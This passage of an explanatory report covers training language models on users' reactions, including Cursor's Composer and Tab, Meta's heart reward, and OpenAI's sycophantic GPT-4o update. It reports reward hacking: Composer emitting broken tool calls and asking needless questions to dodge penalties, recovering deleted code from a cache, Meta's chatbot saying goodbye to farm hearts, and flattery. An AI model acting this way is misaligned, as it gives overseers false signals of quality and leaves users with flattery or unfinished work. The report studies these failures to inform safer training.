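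To find out why, they changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Giving the chatbot the role of a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger models became clearly less harmful only when the susceptible users' messages no longer differed in style from the others'. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also better at exploiting a tone that only hints at it.

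### Harmful drift from harmless feedback

Errors can build up even when the user's reaction is sincere, accurate and well meant. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) ran repeated rounds of the kind of self-distillation used in SDPO, in which the model rereads its answer with the user's reply in view. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely, and a simulated user praised the refusals. The share of unseen harmful requests that the model complied with still rose from 31% to as much as 55%, and to 64% in a variant where the model wrote its answers with the user's advice already in view.

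They suspect that the added text slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, where refusals usually begin. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so the change grows. When they replaced the user with the single word "Excellent", the effect was larger in bigger models, up to 32 billion parameters. With enough training, the answers became nonsense.

The percentages come from near the worst point of each run, because the team chose the round with the highest harm scores before the breakdown. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests didn't have this effect, although the team could find particular harmless requests that did. The result is still a warning for SDPO, whose run of 1,500 simulated replies tested whether the model kept its learned preferences but not whether it still refused harmful requests.

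### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

All the training runs in this section used simulated reactions, and simulated users differ from real ones in relevant ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that the model flatters more than the user in real conversations but less than the user in simulated ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with the customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and the real ones 45%.

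This bears most directly on the τ²-bench result. If Gemini thanks the model more readily than a real airline customer would, the 80% share of failures among the accepted lessons is too high. The WebShop results depend less on how Gemini behaves, because Kongsilp set how often each kind of reaction occurred and Gemini only wrote the messages. But those frequencies are guesses, and the number of give-ups on the first night depends heavily on them. A company with a customer-service bot could check both by running a reader like version 3 on its past conversations and comparing the verdicts with its records of what was booked, refunded or cancelled.

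## Reports from products trained on their users' reactions

A company with a live product can measure from its users' behavior how often they give up politely or thank a model that has failed them. It can also give two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare their reactions. But the company decides which results to publish, often omits definitions and error margins, and outsiders can't check its findings. Its reports of failure are more credible than its reports of success because it has little reason to invent failures.

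### Cursor Tab and the option of showing nothing

Cursor is a code editor built around AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The company first trained on users' reactions with Tab, a feature that suggests the next change to the code, which the user can accept with one key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

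0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and people used Tab as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model improved by making fewer suggestions that users rejected. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions, the new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

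### A new Composer checkpoint every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on live reactions:

1. Users work with the current version, and software in the editor records what they do with its output.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards.
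3. A training step adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through automatic tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch serious declines.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users, and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which DRIFT's training on old ChatGPT answers is not. Jain explains why this matters for the kind of reinforcement learning that Cursor uses on Tab. The gradient of the average reward J is

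∇_θ J = E[ R(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ]

where s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action and R is the reward. The average covers the actions of the current policy. Once training has changed the policy, the old actions no longer represent it, and the company has to release the new version to get fresh ones.

Training on old reactions can also push a useful change too far. If users liked shorter edits from last week's model, training on those reactions would keep shortening the edits after the new model had already made them short enough. Reactions to the new model would show that further shortening no longer helped. Jackson and colleagues mention this risk of over-optimising, and add that even on-policy reactions are so noisy that progress shows only with large batches. Sampling error explains much of the need for large batches. If 10% of requests draw a complaint, the measured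 rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 requests and 0.03 percentage points on a million.

They tested the method on Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

This is rare evidence that training on live reactions can reduce complaints from real users. It also comes close to a case that the DRIFT experiments did not test, in which users complain about answers from the model being trained. But complaints are only one part of Cursor's training signal, and no comparison isolates their effect.

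The changes are small. If the percentages are relative and 10% of requests drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 9.7% would afterwards, or three fewer per thousand requests. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins or number of users, and they don't explain how they recognised dissatisfied messages, which earlier studies found hard. The shorter wait alone could have put users in a better mood. If the same reactions served as both the reward and the test, one would expect some improvement in them even if the code got no better.

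### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which an agent reads a file or uses the terminal:

1. Cursor's training system discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call.
2. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt would probably earn a negative reward.
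3. An attempt with a broken call earned nothing, because it never reached training.
4. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A discarded example causes no update, so training did not directly reward the broken calls. Most likely, training made failed attempts with valid calls less probable, and some of that probability shifted to the broken calls. Discarding invalid calls accidentally gave Composer a way to avoid negative rewards, similar to the zero reward Cursor had deliberately given Tab for showing nothing. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

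The second evasion was harder to spot because the behaviour is often good:

1. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so a bad edit lowers the reward.
2. A clarifying question in place of a risky edit carries no such penalty.
3. Composer asked more questions and edited less. A quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became the worse choice, however rarely the model edited.
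4. The share of responses with edits fell steeply.

Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilised. They don't describe the change.

An invented example shows how such a model can look better on the A/B test's measures. Of 100 requests, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Edits persist in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and users complain about half of the failed edits. The cautious version asks a question on 20 of the hard requests. Two of those 20 users complain, and all 20 then do the work themselves.

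| | Attempts everything | Asks on 20 hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 80 |
| Edits that persist | 74 | 64 |
| Share of edits that persist | 74% | 80% |
| Complaints | 13 | 10 |

The cautious version has fewer complaints and a higher share of lasting edits, but it completes ten fewer tasks. The published results for Composer 1.5 don't include how often each version edited code, so a small effect of this kind is still possible.

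This also narrows the model's behavior, by reducing the range of tasks it attempts. Anyone who trains on complaints runs the same risk, because a model can draw fewer complaints by attempting less. For example, a chatbot that replied to the tenant's request with "Which parts of the email matter to you?" would avoid mistakes in the bullet points by not writing any. A developer can guard against this by tracking how many tasks the model finishes as well as how many complaints it gets.

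Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because real users want the work done, and that each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captured exactly what users wanted, a higher reward would mean a better model. The reward didn't capture this in either evasion, and they credit monitoring with discovering the second.

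Simulated tasks also produce cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, which Cursor found with monitoring agents. The announcement also describes using text hints much as OpenClaw-RL does. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The announcement presents these hints as written for the purpose, not as users' complaints, and it gives no new figures on users' reactions.

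### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published more detail than Cursor about a live test, although Meta trained on praise rather than dissatisfaction. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart, called a Love reaction, on a message, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this signal implicit, though users give it on purpose, as they would a thumbs-up.

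They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart, counting every message without one as a negative example, even when the user hadn't reacted at all. The model still predicted averages well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

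| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with the baseline | Helpfulness score | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages (from 100 to 128). The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for this gain and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version's gain. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may write many, so the true intervals are probably wider and the moderate version's gain may be due to chance.

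They also say they achieved gains of up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and both trained versions had lower safety scores.

The model learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to have one. The aggressive version began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and repeated it when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer had begun to ask more. In each case, a quirk in how the company counted reactions made the model less likely to continue the work.

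The answers also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Length hardly changed, because the team had checked beforehand that the reward model didn't favour long answers. The team didn't measure how varied the answers to one prompt were, so the shift in tone is the closest thing the study has to evidence about narrowing.

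### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The best-known failure of training on users' reactions also involved ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT:

- **Thursday 24 April 2025.** OpenAI begins to release the update, and finishes the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of monitoring, the company sees that the model isn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage.
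- **Monday 28 April.** It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May.** It publishes its detailed account.

The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

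The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes to memory and the freshness of the model's data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

To see how this could happen, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two scores, a main one that penalises flattery and one predicted from users' ratings.

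| Answer | Main score | User-rating score | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on ratings passes about 29%. Two new signals that both favour agreeable answers, each with a weight of 20%, could therefore cause harm only when combined, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

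OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the weights or a version of the update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release failed for different reasons:

- **Offline tests** mostly looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve.
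- **Expert testers** didn't name flattery as a problem. Some did report that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive.

So the only warning came from people's impressions, and the company overruled it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may be difficult. Han and colleagues found that hearts were easy to predict from a chatbot's answers but warned that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

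OpenAI responded in two days, which was fast for a company that released named updates every few months. A company training on a five-hour cycle could produce nine or ten new checkpoints in that time. At that pace, automatic tests would have to catch most problems, but in OpenAI's case the automatic tests were the ones that looked good.

### Complaints about correct answers

OpenAI's signal was explicit, so its case is only an analogy for training on complaints. The analogy is close in one respect, since users can complain about a correct answer because they don't like it. If the chatbot correctly tells the tenant that the landlord may raise the rent, the tenant may well reply, "That can't be right."

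A thumbs-up can reward flattery directly, and training only on complaints avoids this. But if flattering answers draw fewer complaints than frank ones, frank answers will be overrepresented among the rejected answers, and training will still push the model towards flattery. The results with simulated users who rewarded harmful advice show how far a model can go to please users.

Han and colleagues at Meta ran into a similar problem with real users. Their reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. They tried to filter out these cases with a small safety classifier, but it barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward instead. WildReward corrected the labels directly, which worked much better in its own tests.

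A written complaint is at least easier to check than a thumbs-down. A developer can check "I asked for three bullet points" against the user's request, and can check "That can't be right", written in reply to an answer about rent law, against the law itself.

### What users are told and can refuse

Most large chatbot services now train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. The table draws on Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* and Cursor's own pages.

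| Service | Starting position | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for personal accounts | A setting, or temporary chats |
| Claude | On unless the user declines | A setting, which also shortens storage from up to five years to 30 days |
| Gemini | On | A setting, which also stops saving chats to the user's history |
| Microsoft Copilot | On for conversation activity, off for voice | Separate settings |
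| Meta AI | On | No way to refuse in the US; a form in the UK and EU |
| GitHub Copilot | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ plans since 24 April 2026 | A setting |
| Cursor | Off for team accounts | Privacy Mode |

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes Claude users as opting in to training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings*, counts Anthropic among the companies whose settings allow training by default. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Kantrowitz that labels such as "Improve the model for everyone" obscure what the companies do by implying that anyone who refuses is making the product worse.

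Few of these notices make clear that a user's reaction can be used to grade a response. GitHub's list is unusually specific and includes suggestions the user accepted or changed, as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* mentions prompts and "editor actions" among the data it may train on when Privacy Mode is off. A user could read that without realising that an irritated message to Composer may make similar answers less likely for everyone else.

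Settings that let users refuse training have limits. Engadget notes that refusal applies only to future training, so a company keeps what its models have already learned. With a five-hour cycle, a reaction could affect a released model on the same day, before the user has thought about the settings. A choice may also cover less than the user expects. People with non-commercial licences from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, must opt out of detailed data sharing again on every new machine. Cursor's Privacy Mode covers the editor, but Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that Grok Bot, a personal agent, has separate data flows. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers found a potential problem while developing that agent, before its release in August 2026.

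The setting that lets a product train on conversations may affect people other than the user who controls it. If a tenant pastes in an email from their landlord, only the tenant can refuse to share the conversation for training.

Because of these rules, the reactions used for training come mostly from individuals who left training on. Anthropic's change leaves out its business, government and education services, GitHub exempts its Business and Enterprise plans along with students and teachers, and Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams. A programmer working alone may accept an edit that a company's code reviewers would reject, so training on that programmer's reactions could teach the model to write code that doesn't meet the company's standard.
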